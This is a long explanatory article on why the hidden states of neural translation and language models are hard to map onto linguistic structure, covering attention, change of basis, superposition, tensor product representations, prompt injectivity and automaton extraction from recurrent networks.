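# Why the hidden states of neural sequence models are hard to map onto linguistic structure

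## Hidden states, linguistic structure and the problem of relating them

A neural sequence model, such as a neural translation system or the large language model behind a chatbot, represents each word or piece of a word as vectors, which are long lists of real numbers. These vectors are the model's hidden states, and it computes its output from them. Linguists describe the same text by sorting words into classes such as noun and verb, marking them as singular or plural, and drawing trees to show which word depends on which. Nobody designs the hidden states to match these descriptions, and researchers have spent about a decade trying to find out how closely they do. The answer matters to people who have to repair these systems or decide whether to rely on their output.

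### How a translation network computes its hidden states

Text enters the network as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. A common method, byte-pair encoding, keeps frequent strings of letters whole and cuts rare words into pieces. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, give the example of the German verb form *einkesselte* ("closed in on"), which the method cuts into *ein*, *kes*, *sel* and *te*. A grammarian would divide it into the prefix *ein*, the stem *kessel* and the past-tense ending *te*. So the units differ a little from those of linguistics even before the network computes anything.

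Each token then gets a vector, called its embedding. *Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, 2019) describes the embeddings as the columns of a matrix, with one column for each vocabulary entry and far fewer rows than columns. In translation systems, training usually sets the numbers in this matrix along with the network's other weights.

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, designed a recurrent network that set the pattern for the next few years. It has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which produces the translation. The encoder takes the tokens in order and computes

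$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state from the previous step, and $f$ is a nonlinear function with learned weights. Because $h_{t-1}$ depends on everything before it, $h_t$ can carry information about the whole sentence up to that point. A second network runs over the sentence from right to left, and the encoder joins the two results end to end. Bahdanau and colleagues used 1,000 numbers in each direction, so every source token ended up with a hidden state of 2,000 numbers. One coordinate of such a vector is a neuron.

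Earlier encoder-decoders gave the decoder a single vector of fixed length for the whole sentence, and their quality dropped on long sentences. Attention replaces that vector with a fresh summary for each target word. Number the source tokens $i$ and the target words $j$. A small network scores how well each source state $h_i$ matches the decoder's previous state. A function called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights $\alpha_{j,i}$ that add up to one. The source context for target word $j$ is then the weighted sum

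$$c_j = \sum_i \alpha_{j,i} h_i$$

The decoder computes its new state from its previous state, the previous target word and this context, $s_j = g(s_{j-1}, y_{j-1}, c_j)$, and then uses the new state to compute a probability for every word in the vocabulary. On English-to-French news, with training sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with a human translation, from 0 to 100) from 17.82 to 26.75.

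Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the human translations in a large collection of sentence pairs. It places no other constraint on the hidden states, so it does not favour a vector in which one particular coordinate, say number 412, stands for the plural.

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, which drops recurrence. A recurrent network is slow because it must compute the states for tokens 1 to 19 before the state for token 20, as *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) explains. In each layer, a transformer instead computes each token's new vector from a weighted sum over the vectors of the same sentence (self-attention) and passes the result through a small feed-forward network. The original transformer had six encoder layers and six decoder layers, with 512 numbers per token at each layer. The decoder also applies attention to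 the encoder's output, much as in the recurrent design. Because each token has a vector at every layer, identifying a hidden state requires naming both the token and the layer.

Large language models are mostly transformers too, usually with a single stack of layers that reads a prompt and continues it. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper on Cohere's entry to the yearly WMT translation competition, reports that machine translation has almost fully moved to such models. For the same competition, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, prompted language models to produce a pool of candidate translations by repeated refinement, then had language models compare the candidates in pairs and vote. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) notes that these models can learn to translate even without explicit training on sentence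 pairs. A prevailing hypothesis is that their training text happens to contain translated passages. If so, no engineer built a translation component, and there is no obvious place in the network to look for one.

### What a linguist records about a sentence

Take *Menschen beschreibt Putin*, a German sentence from the tutorial for Moses, an open-source toolkit for statistical translation. It means "Putin describes people", although word for word it runs "people describes Putin". A linguist can write down what a reader of German works out:

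| Word | Part of speech | Number | Role | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Menschen* (people) | noun | plural | object | *beschreibt* |
| *beschreibt* (describes) | verb | singular | root of the sentence | none |
| *Putin* | proper noun | singular | subject | *beschreibt* |

The part of speech is the word's class. The singular verb agrees in number with *Putin* and not with *Menschen*, so *Putin* is the subject, the one who does the describing, and *Menschen* is the object. The last column lists the dependency tree, in which every word except the root depends on one other word. Reversing the order to *Putin beschreibt Menschen* does not change the tree. All these descriptions are discrete. A word either is the subject or is not, and no cell of the table can hold an intermediate value such as 0.37.

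### The same sentence in a statistical and a neural system

Before neural networks, machine translation systems were usually statistical. Their output came with a derivation, the list of rules that produced it. Each rule was a pair of phrases or, in some systems, a grammar rule covering both languages. In the Moses tutorial, the system translates *das ist ein kleines haus* as "this is a small house". Its phrase table pairs *das ist* with "this is" at a probability of 0.8 and with "it is" at 0.2. On request, the program prints the source of each piece of the output: "this is" from *das ist*, "a" from *ein*, "small" from *kleines*, and "house" from *haus*.

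Suppose an engineer wants to know why the system produced "it is a small house", an example from the tutorial, instead of "this is a small house". The printed derivation shows that "it is" was used to translate *das ist*. The phrase table also contains "this is", with a higher probability, and the system's total score, which combines parts for translation, fluency, reordering and length, is better for "this is a small house" (−28.923 against −30.327). The problem is therefore in the search, not the table or the scoring. In this run the user had told the program to retrieve only one entry per phrase, and a rough advance estimate ranked "it is" slightly ahead of "this is", which is presumably why the program kept "it is". Lifting the limit brings "this" back.

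If the recurrent network of Bahdanau and colleagues is given the same sentence and its output also begins with "it", the engineer can print every number the network computed. The six source states, including one for the end-of-sentence marker, contain 12,000 numbers. For the first target word there are also six attention weights, a context vector of 2,000 numbers, a decoder state of 1,000, and a list of probabilities in which "it" ranks above "this". Of the intermediate numbers, only the attention weights have an obvious interpretation. If most of the weight lies on *das*, the engineer learns that the right source position fed into the choice, but not why "it" received a higher probability than "this". The engineer also has no entry for *das ist* to correct, because the network spreads the information a phrase table keeps in one line over weights that it also uses for every other sentence.

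Even the attention weights do not reliably show which source word an output word translates. Koehn and Knowles compared them with the output of fast-align, a standard statistical tool that matches each output word to its source word. In five of six translation directions, the source word with the most attention was the one fast-align chose for 72.5% to 78.0% of output words. From German to English, the figure was 14.9%. In their example from that direction, the attention was always one position away from the expected word, although the system translated well, and they knew of no intuitive explanation. They also noted that the encoder mixes the context of the entire sentence into every $h_i$, so weight on position $i$ is not weight on word $i$ alone.

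However, readable rules are not necessarily linguistic. The Moses tutorial defines a phrase as any sequence of words, with no grammatical motivation, and its plain phrase-based model wrongly translates *Menschen beschreibt Putin* as "people describes putin". A second version, which adds part-of-speech tags on the English side, produces "putin describes people" once the engineer lowers the penalty on reordering. This is mainly because a separate model of tag sequences scores singular noun, singular verb, plural noun well above the reverse order (−11.731 against −17.770). Grammar affected the translation because someone had added it to the model, and the engineer could see its effect in a labelled score.

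### The claim about hidden states, and its three parts

In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017) argued that the rules of statistical translation make linguistic sense, whereas a neural system represents all its internal information as real-valued vectors or matrices. Hidden states are hard to associate with language structures, they wrote, which makes the translation process very difficult to understand and the system very difficult to debug. This problem, which others have since described in similar terms, motivated their method for measuring how much each word contributes to a hidden state.

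*Neural Machine Translation*, a later review by Tan, Wang and colleagues (2020), repeats the passage almost word for word, but adds that the vectors are high-dimensional and leaves out the mention of debugging. The repetition is weak confirmation because Yang Liu and Maosong Sun co-wrote both papers.

Others reached similar views separately. Koehn and Knowles listed poor interpretability as a seventh challenge, with the reasons for a word choice "buried in large matrices of real-numbered values", but said they had not examined it empirically. Isabelle and Cherry (2017), in *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, wrote English sentences to test particular difficulties of translation into French. They observed that the weaknesses of statistical systems, and the reasons for them, had usually been clear, but that both are harder to identify in neural systems. These judgements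 deserve some weight because they come from people who had worked with both kinds of system, but none of them is a measurement.

Ding and colleagues also gave too little support for the step from "real-valued" to "hard to interpret". Moses computes with real numbers too, but an engineer can interpret its −11.731 because its programmers defined this number as the score of the tag sequence. The coordinates of a hidden state have no such assigned meanings, and training need not give them any. The mathematical reasons for this include the freedom to change the axes and the packing of many features into fewer dimensions.

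This problem combines three separate claims: that hidden states have no obvious mapping to linguistic structure, that neural systems are therefore hard to debug, and that users have weak grounds for trusting them. The first concerns the vectors themselves, and a mapping may exist even if nobody finds it obvious. Researchers can test for one by trying to predict parts of speech or syntax trees from hidden states, and by changing the states to see whether the output changes as a linguistic interpretation implies.

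Mapping hidden states onto linguistic structure does not automatically let engineers debug a system. Someone could locate subjects and objects in the hidden states and still not know why the network produced "it". Engineers can also fix a system without interpreting its hidden states. Koehn and Knowles gave *Schaue um dich herum* ("Look around you"), a line from film subtitles, to networks trained on different texts. The one trained only on translations of the Koran produced "Take heed of your own souls", and the one trained only on software texts produced "Switches to paused". A network trained on all the collections translated the line correctly.

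The argument about trust appears in another review with the same main title, *Neural Machine Translation* (2020), which calls the neural model a black box and very risky where people must know how and why a translation was produced. Ding and colleagues did not mention trust. But most readers of a translation never saw a derivation, even when the system had one. Obvious errors gave them some protection. Koehn and Knowles found that a statistical system, given the unknown verb *einkesselte*, copied it into the English and produced "police einkesselte him", while the neural system produced "police stabbed him". A reader who knew no German would notice the first error but miss the second, however well anyone understood the hidden states.

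## Mathematical reasons why a vector has no single linguistic reading

Because training constrains only a network's output, two networks can produce identical translations from very different hidden states.

### The choice of axes

Suppose a network's hidden states have only two coordinates, with (1, 0) standing for "noun" and (0, 1) for "plural". The word *dogs* is both, so its state is the sum, (1, 1). The singular noun *dog* has the state (1, 0), and the plural verb *bark* has (0, 1). A linguist could easily interpret these states, because the first coordinate marks nouns and the second marks plurals.

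Rotating the plane by 45 degrees moves *dogs* to (0, 1.41), *dog* to (0.71, 0.71) and *bark* to (−0.71, 0.71). The second neuron now has the same value for *dog*, a singular noun, and *bark*, a plural verb, and the first is zero for *dogs*, the only plural noun. Yet the network's output need not change. If the next layer detected plurals by multiplying the state by the weights (0, 1), the weights (−0.71, 0.71) now give the same results. For *dogs*, the result is −0.71 × 0 + 0.71 × 1.41 = 1, as before.

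The same holds for any invertible matrix $M$. If $h$ is the hidden state and $W$ the next layer's weights, then

$$W h = (W M^{-1})(M h)$$

so a network with states $Mh$ and weights $WM^{-1}$ behaves exactly like the original. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use this argument to explain why nobody should expect the individual coordinates of a word embedding to mean anything.

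$M$ need not be a rotation. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, start with "noun", "singular" and "animal" as three perpendicular axes and re-express them as (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1). This changes the angle between "noun" and "singular" from 90 degrees to about 114 without affecting the system's outward behaviour, so the behaviour of a linear system does not determine the angles between its features either. If a researcher finds two grammatical categories at right angles, this must be because of how training happened to set the weights.

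This freedom is limited to linear operations, but networks also apply non-linear functions to each neuron separately. A common one, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. On the original axes, it leaves all three word vectors unchanged. On the rotated axes, it turns *bark* from (−0.71, 0.71) into (0, 0.71), which is half of *dogs* at (0, 1.41). No linear weights can then give 1 for the noun *dogs* and 0 for the verb *bark*, so the next layer's weights cannot undo the effect of the rotation. Wherever such a function acts, the neurons' own axes matter, and training may favor features that line up with them. Elhage and colleagues call these axes a privileged basis, but stress that features often don't line up with it.

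In a transformer, functions of this kind act inside the feed-forward networks. The vector passed between layers undergoes mostly linear operations, so there is less reason to interpret its individual coordinates. But even in this vector, researchers have found unusually large values concentrated in particular neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) count this as indirect evidence that networks' representations tend to align with their coordinate axes, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

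After a change of basis, a linguistic category can still be read from the hidden states by anyone who knows the right direction. For example, the weights (−0.71, 0.71) recover "plural" perfectly from the rotated states. But because the basis can change, we should not expect a linguistic category to have its own neuron.

### More features than dimensions

A rotation keeps one direction for each axis, but a network may have to represent more features than it has dimensions. For example, a word might name a city, be in all capitals, and be inside a quotation. A plane has only two perpendicular directions, but three arrows of length one fit in it at 120 degrees to each other: (1, 0) for "city", (−0.5, 0.87) for "capitals" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "quotation". The state of a word is the sum of the arrows for its features. To test for a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the state with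 that feature's arrow (it multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results) and applies a ReLU.

| Active features | Hidden state | Dot products (city, capitals, quotation) | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| city | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| city, capitals | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the layer recovers it exactly, because the ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. With two, the layer recovers both at half strength. With all three, the arrows cancel, and PARIS in a quotation gets the same state as a word with none of these features, so no later layer can recover the difference.

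How much this matters depends on how often the features coincide. If each occurs independently on 5% of words, at least two of the three coincide on about 0.7% of words, but if each occurs on half of all words, that rises to 50% and the code is useless. The code works only if features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent.

Elhage and colleagues call this kind of storage superposition and explain why it needs the non-linear step. Without the ReLU, a word whose only feature is "city" gives false readings of −0.5 for the other two features, a total squared error of 0.5. If the network instead gives "city" and "capitals" an axis each and leaves out "quotation", the error is 1 for words whose only feature is "quotation" and 0 for words with only one of the other two. That averages 0.33 if the three kinds of word are equally common. Shrinking the three arrows of the triangle can lower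 its error to 0.33 but no further, so storing the third feature doesn't reduce a purely linear network's error.

Elhage and colleagues confirmed this by training small networks to compress 20 artificial features into five dimensions and then restore them. The linear networks kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. Networks with a final ReLU did the same when every feature was always active, but as the features became rarer, they stored more than five, beginning with the less important ones. In a larger test, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the feature vectors formed opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would carry over from these toy networks to real ones. Real hidden states do have more dimensions, however. A space of 512 dimensions holds at most 512 perpendicular directions,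 but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with the dimension, so each feature need interfere only slightly with the others.

The argument from superposition is weaker for basic grammar. Superposition is most useful for rare features, such as the mention of a particular person. Grammatical number and part of speech are common, since almost every English noun is singular or plural and every word has a part of speech. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature in a toy network more frequent, the directions representing the other features moved away from that feature's direction. If language models behave similarly, number and part of speech should be easier to isolate than most of what a hidden state contains.

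A change of axes and superposition can each produce a neuron that is active for unrelated things. Solinsky and Pakhomov cite a neuron in an image classifier that is active for both lipstick and wild boars, and they attribute such cases to the change of axes. If that is the only cause, some other set of axes gives lipstick and boars a coordinate each. Under superposition, as when three features share a plane, no set of axes gives every feature its own coordinate. A researcher then needs more directions than there are neurons, and sparse autoencoders try to learn such a set. The researcher must also assume that few of these directions are active at once, because otherwise many different combinations add up to the same vector.

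### Binding words to their roles

Adding up features also loses information about who did what to whom. If a sentence's vector is the sum of its word vectors, "dog chases cat" and "cat chases dog" have the same vector, because the order of addition makes no difference. Distances between separate word vectors have a similar limitation. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) point out in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* that a method based on distance alone cannot distinguish "the cat chases the mouse" from "the mouse chases the cat". It can show that two words are linked, but not which one is the subject.

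*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) centres its case against neural networks as theories of the mind on this kind of difficulty. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic: anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain if the mind works with symbols, because the symbol for Mary is literally a part of both thoughts. A network might instead use a set of features such as "John-subject", "loves" and "Mary-object", but then "Mary-object" and "Mary-subject" are unrelated primitives that share only the spelling of "Mary".

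Feature sets also fail for longer sentences. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" yields the same set as "John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally", since "Mary-object" doesn't specify whether she is loved or hated. Features such as "person who hates Sally" could distinguish the two, but Fodor and Pylyshyn estimated that this approach would take about as many primitive features as there are sentences. They accepted that a network could implement a system of symbols, but objected that the symbols would then provide the explanation. *Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma in which a network theory either fails to explain systematic thought or explains it by building the symbols it was meant to replace. A network that implemented symbols would, however, make it easier to map hidden states onto grammar.

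The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky began his work on the problem as a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, gives one vector $f$ to each content item, the filler, and another vector $r$ to each structural position, the role. To bind them, he multiplies every coordinate of the filler by every coordinate of the role. The result is a matrix, the outer product $f r^\top$. A tensor product representation is the sum of these matrices over all the bindings in a structure:

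$$T = \sum_i f_i r_i^\top$$

Let *dog* be (1, 0) and *cat* (0, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, gives

$$T_{\text{dog chases cat}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad T_{\text{cat chases dog}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows stand for words and the columns for roles. Multiplying the matrix by the column vector (1, 0) recovers the subject. The result is (1, 0), which is *dog*, for the first sentence and (0, 1), which is *cat*, for the second. Smolensky calls this unbinding and proved that it is exact whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

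These matrices are easy to interpret only because the vectors are convenient. Change the object role to (1, 1) and they become

$$T'_{\text{dog chases cat}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad T'_{\text{cat chases dog}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The vector that unbinds the subject must give 1 when multiplied by the subject role and 0 when multiplied by the object role, so it is now (1, −1). It still yields *dog* for the first sentence and *cat* for the second. A researcher who used the subject role itself, (1, 0), would get (1, 1) for the first sentence, an equal mix of *dog* and *cat*, even though the code is orderly.

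The hidden states cannot settle which of the two object roles is the real one. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, model a hidden state as

$$h = W \, \mathrm{vec}(T) + b$$

where $\mathrm{vec}(T)$ is the matrix written out as one long vector, and the output map, made up of $W$ and $b$, converts it into a vector of the right size. Replace every filler $f$ by $Af$ and every role $r$ by $Br$, where $A$ and $B$ are any invertible matrices. Then $T$ becomes $A T B^\top$, and

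$$\mathrm{vec}(A T B^\top) = (B \otimes A)\,\mathrm{vec}(T)$$

where $B \otimes A$ is also an invertible matrix. Replacing $W$ by $W (B \otimes A)^{-1}$ gives exactly the same hidden state as before. So the fillers and roles are fixed only up to invertible transformations, which the output map absorbs. Two researchers could fit the same hidden states equally well and disagree about whether subject and object are perpendicular.

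Two readings of the same vector could also differ in what the roles are. Smolensky describes codes whose roles are numbered positions, and others whose roles are contexts, such as "comes after *chases* and ends the sentence". In English subject-verb-object sentences, the subject always comes first, so a code based on position fits as well as a code based on grammar. A German sentence like *Menschen beschreibt Putin* ("Putin describes people"), where the object comes first, could help distinguish the two.

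Even with tensor products, a single subject role and a single object role give "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" the same sum as "John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally". Smolensky's scheme avoids this by allowing roles that are themselves products, such as the product of "subject" and "loves", but these roles make the representation much larger. If words take 100 numbers and simple roles take 10, binding a word to a simple role takes 1,000 numbers, and binding it to a role that includes the verb takes 100,000. A network with far smaller hidden states could hold only a compressed version.

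Smolensky did not end the argument with Fodor and Pylyshyn. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists his model among several proposed answers and observes that it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge. His theorem establishes the narrower point that a vector can hold a complete record of who did what to whom. Whether training produces such vectors is a separate question, which researchers have investigated by fitting tensor products to the states of trained networks.

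### Tokens, words and the place where information sits

Linguists assign labels to words and morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words), whereas a network has one vector per token. For example, splitting the German verb *einkesselte* into four tokens breaks its stem in two. Conversely, if the tokeniser keeps *dogs* whole, one vector must represent both the noun and its plural ending.

Researchers therefore need a rule for deriving a word's vector from the vectors of its tokens. The simplest, which Diego-Simón and colleagues mention, is to average them. Suppose that in some layer only the last of the four tokens in *einkesselte* has a past-tense component, with a strength of 1. Averaging reduces it to 0.25, while a past-tense verb that is a single token keeps its strength of 1. Using only the last token of each word would give 1 for both verbs, so the difference comes from the researcher's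 rule and not from the network.

Information about a word can also be in the hidden state of a different word. A language model that continues a text normally computes each token's state from only that token and the ones before it. *Menschen beschreibt Putin* ("Putin describes people") and *Menschen beschreiben Putin* ("people describe Putin") begin with the same word, so in such a model *Menschen* has the same hidden states in both sentences, although it is the object of the first and the subject of the second. The hidden states can differ only from the verb onward. The encoder of Bahdanau and colleagues does not have this restriction, because its second network processes the sentence from right to left.

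For this reason, it can make sense to look for a sentence's content at its end. Zhang and McCoy looked for the subject, verb and object of English sentences in the hidden state of the full stop, where earlier studies had found the content of the preceding sentence. A linguist would not normally mark the subject at the full stop. But someone who examined only the subject noun could find nothing there and wrongly conclude that the model had not stored the noun's role.

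A mapping is still possible despite these difficulties, but a negative result applies only to the positions and averaging rule that the researcher tried. Trying more of them increases the chance that one will seem to match by luck.

### Why nearly everything is present in some form

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that the usual kind of language model almost never loses information about the prompt, even though a transformer compresses the whole prompt into vectors of fixed size. With probability one over the random initial weights, the map from prompts to the last token's hidden state is injective, meaning that any two different prompts produce different states. This holds both before training and after any finite number of training steps.

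The proof treats the squared distance between the last states of two different prompts as a function of the network's weights. Because the operations in a transformer are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues ruled out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different last states. For instance, one attention head can put almost all its attention on the first token where the prompts differ. Random initial weights therefore have probability zero of making the two states identical. Gradient descent steps do not collapse a region with volume onto a set without volume, so the probability is still zero after training. Since the vocabulary and the maximum length are finite, there are finitely many pairs of prompts,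 and the result holds for all of them at once.

Exceptions exist, but someone has to create them, for example by giving two vocabulary entries the same embedding. The theorem also assumes exact real numbers and plain gradient descent. In practice, computers round and developers usually train large models with more elaborate methods, so tests on trained models matter. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two the same in any layer of any model they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last.

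They also turned hidden states back into text. Given the states of all tokens at one layer, their program tries vocabulary entries as the first token until the resulting state matches the given one, then does the same for each later token. It uses the model's gradients to choose which entries to try first. For GPT-2 Small, an early language model, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average.

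If the text can be recovered from the hidden states, so can anything that can be derived from the text. One could reconstruct a sentence from its hidden states, pass it to a grammar program and obtain a syntax tree. The hidden states contain the tree only in the sense that the written sentence does, since the grammar program supplies the analysis. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe (a small model that predicts a label from hidden states) fails, the information is not missing, which is right within the limits of the theorem. Their claim that injectivity gives probing and causal studies a sound foundation is harder to accept. The theorem holds equally for a network with random weights that has never processed a sentence, so it cannot support the idea that a trained network has learned any grammar.

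Suppose the hidden state is a single number, with 1 for "the dog barks", 2 for "the dogs bark", 3 for "the cat sleeps" and 4 for "the cats sleep". This code is injective, and it determines grammatical number exactly, because the plural sentences are the even ones. But no single cut-off separates 2 and 4 from 1 and 3, so anyone who wants to extract the plural has to know the numbering scheme already.

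### Linear or non-linear

Whether a property is present therefore matters less than how simple an operation can extract it and whether the network performs that operation itself. Sutter and colleagues distinguish two rival views of how networks encode information. Under the linear representation hypothesis, information lies in linear subspaces of the hidden states, such as lines and planes through the origin, with single neurons as a special case. Under the non-linear representation hypothesis, it may lie in subspaces of any shape, including curved ones.

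Elhage and colleagues favour the linear view, mainly because networks consist largely of linear operations. A single layer can pick out a direction, whereas a network generally needs several layers to retrieve information from a non-linear code, which they think is usually inefficient. They also point to word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" leads to "queen". Sutter and colleagues report the opposing argument that networks compute non-linear functions and so need not, in principle, store information linearly. They cite several studies that found concepts stored in other ways. The efficiency argument is a reason to expect linear codes to be common, which is compatible with a few well-documented exceptions.

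Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that some of the disagreement depends on what counts as a feature. Suppose one coordinate is 1 when the subject is plural, another is 1 when the verb is plural, and each is 0 otherwise. Both properties are linear, but agreement between subject and verb is not, because it holds at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and fails at (0, 1) and (1, 0), and no straight line separates the two pairs. If the network adds a third coordinate that is 1 only when both words are plural, agreement becomes linear too, because the first coordinate plus the second, minus twice the third, is 0 when the subject and verb agree and 1 when they do not.

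Zhang and McCoy formalise the linear hypothesis as a plain sum of concept vectors and criticise it for treating a hidden state as a bag of concepts. But a tensor product representation is also a sum, and after the output map "dog as subject" is a direction like any other. The tensor product adds a relation between directions, because it builds "dog as subject" and "dog as object" from the same filler. A plain list of concepts would leave them as unrelated as Fodor and Pylyshyn's "Mary-subject" and "Mary-object".

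Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they may re-express the hidden states with any invertible function. Such a match is therefore not evidence that the network uses the algorithm. Allowing only linear codes avoids this problem but may miss a property that the network stores and uses in some other form.

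## Small networks and simple sentences whose structure is known in advance

A method for interpreting hidden states is easiest to judge when researchers already know what structure it should find. Researchers have therefore trained small networks on artificial languages and strings of digits, or given large models sentences from a fixed template, and then tried to recover the known structure from the hidden states.

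### Extracting automata from recurrent networks

Some of the earliest work of this kind tried to extract finite automata from recurrent networks. A finite automaton has a limited number of states, reads a string one symbol at a time and looks up its next state in a table. If it ends in an accepting state, the string belongs to the language. For example, an automaton for the strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of each needs four states, one for each combination of odd and even, and every new symbol changes one of the two parities. A recurrent network trained to recognise the same strings also moves from state to state, but its states are vectors, and there is no limit to how many it can reach. To extract an automaton, the researcher has to decide which vectors count as the same state.

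*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) describes two older ways to group a network's hidden vectors into the states of an automaton. The first divides the range of every neuron into equal intervals and treats each resulting box as one state. With two intervals per neuron, eight neurons give 256 boxes, but 50 neurons give about a quadrillion. The second collects vectors that the network actually reaches and sorts them into a chosen number of clusters. Both methods fix the groups before extraction starts, so neither can correct a group that mixes vectors that lead to different behavior.

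Weiss and colleagues' method starts with all vectors in one group and adds groups as the network's behaviour requires. It uses L\*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton from answers to two kinds of question: whether a given string belongs to the language, and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the answer must include a string that it misclassifies.

For the first kind of question, the program runs the string through the network, which accepts or rejects it. For the second, the program explores the proposed automaton and the grouped vectors side by side. Suppose that the strings 0 and 00 lead to the same group of vectors but to different states of the automaton. Some continuation must then separate them, such as another 0 in the parity language, where 00 belongs to the language and 000 does not. The program runs both longer strings through the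 network. If the network classifies either one differently from the automaton, L\* has its counterexample and revises the proposal. If the classifications match, the grouping was too coarse, and a classifier splits the group.

Weiss and colleagues tried this on seven standard test languages, including the parity language, with one network for each. The method recovered the correct automaton every time in under two seconds. On more complicated random languages, it recovered the exact intended automaton in 36 of 54 cases. By contrast, after 1,000 seconds the grid of boxes had not produced a complete automaton for any of the random-language networks they tried, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

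The method also exposed networks that only seemed to have learned their language. One network had correctly classified 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings as email addresses or other text. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The method never settled on an automaton for this network. After three minutes, its proposed automaton had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton describes what this network learned, in which case the failed extraction was informative about the network.

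Even a successful extraction shows which strings the network treats alike but not how its vectors encode the differences. L\* builds the automaton from the network's accept-or-reject outputs and uses the hidden states only to help find counterexamples. Finite automata are also poor models of language, because they cannot track nesting of unlimited depth. When Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from networks trained on balanced parentheses, each counterexample typically added one level of nesting, and the automata reached eight levels before the networks' own errors dominated.

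### Fitting tensor products to hidden states

A second line of work starts from a hypothesis about the vectors themselves. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) asked whether recurrent networks learn Smolensky's code, the sum of fillers each multiplied by its role. They trained networks to encode a string of up to six digits as a single vector and then reproduce the string from it.

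To test a network, they took the digits as fillers, chose a set of roles, and adjusted the filler vectors, the role vectors and the output map to make the tensor product's vectors as close as possible to the network's. They then replaced the network's encoder with the fitted tensor product and left its decoder unchanged. Substitution accuracy is the share of strings that the decoder still reproduces correctly. This is a better test than numerical closeness, because a vector can be close to the original and still lack information the decoder needs.

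The choice of roles made a large difference. The table shows three ways of assigning roles to the string 3116, with the results for networks that read from left to right.

| Roles | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 | Substitution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position from the left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.87 |
| Position from the right | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Both | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 2 | 4 and 1 | over 0.99 |

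Other networks received a tree along with each string and combined the digits in the order given by the tree. Roles based on positions in the tree fitted these networks well, and no other roles did. A third design, which read in both directions, matched none of the six role schemes, but it reproduced only 83% of the strings.

The results were less encouraging for four sentence encoders of the time. A scheme that assigns every word the same role, and so ignores word order, usually fitted them about as well as schemes based on positions or trees. Trees clearly helped in one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For SPINN, which builds its vectors along a syntax tree, a classifier gave the same answer for the formula's vector as for the original in 76% of cases when the formula used tree roles, and in 58% when it ignored order. The researchers suggested that the encoders'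 training tasks had not required much structure.

A later study by McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), supports this explanation. They trained several kinds of network, including transformers, to copy, reverse or interleave letters. Roles based on a letter's position counted from both ends fitted all the networks, with average accuracies of at least 0.97, while a scheme that ignored order fitted none. When the task was to sort letters alphabetically, so that input order no longer mattered, the scheme that ignored order fitted well.

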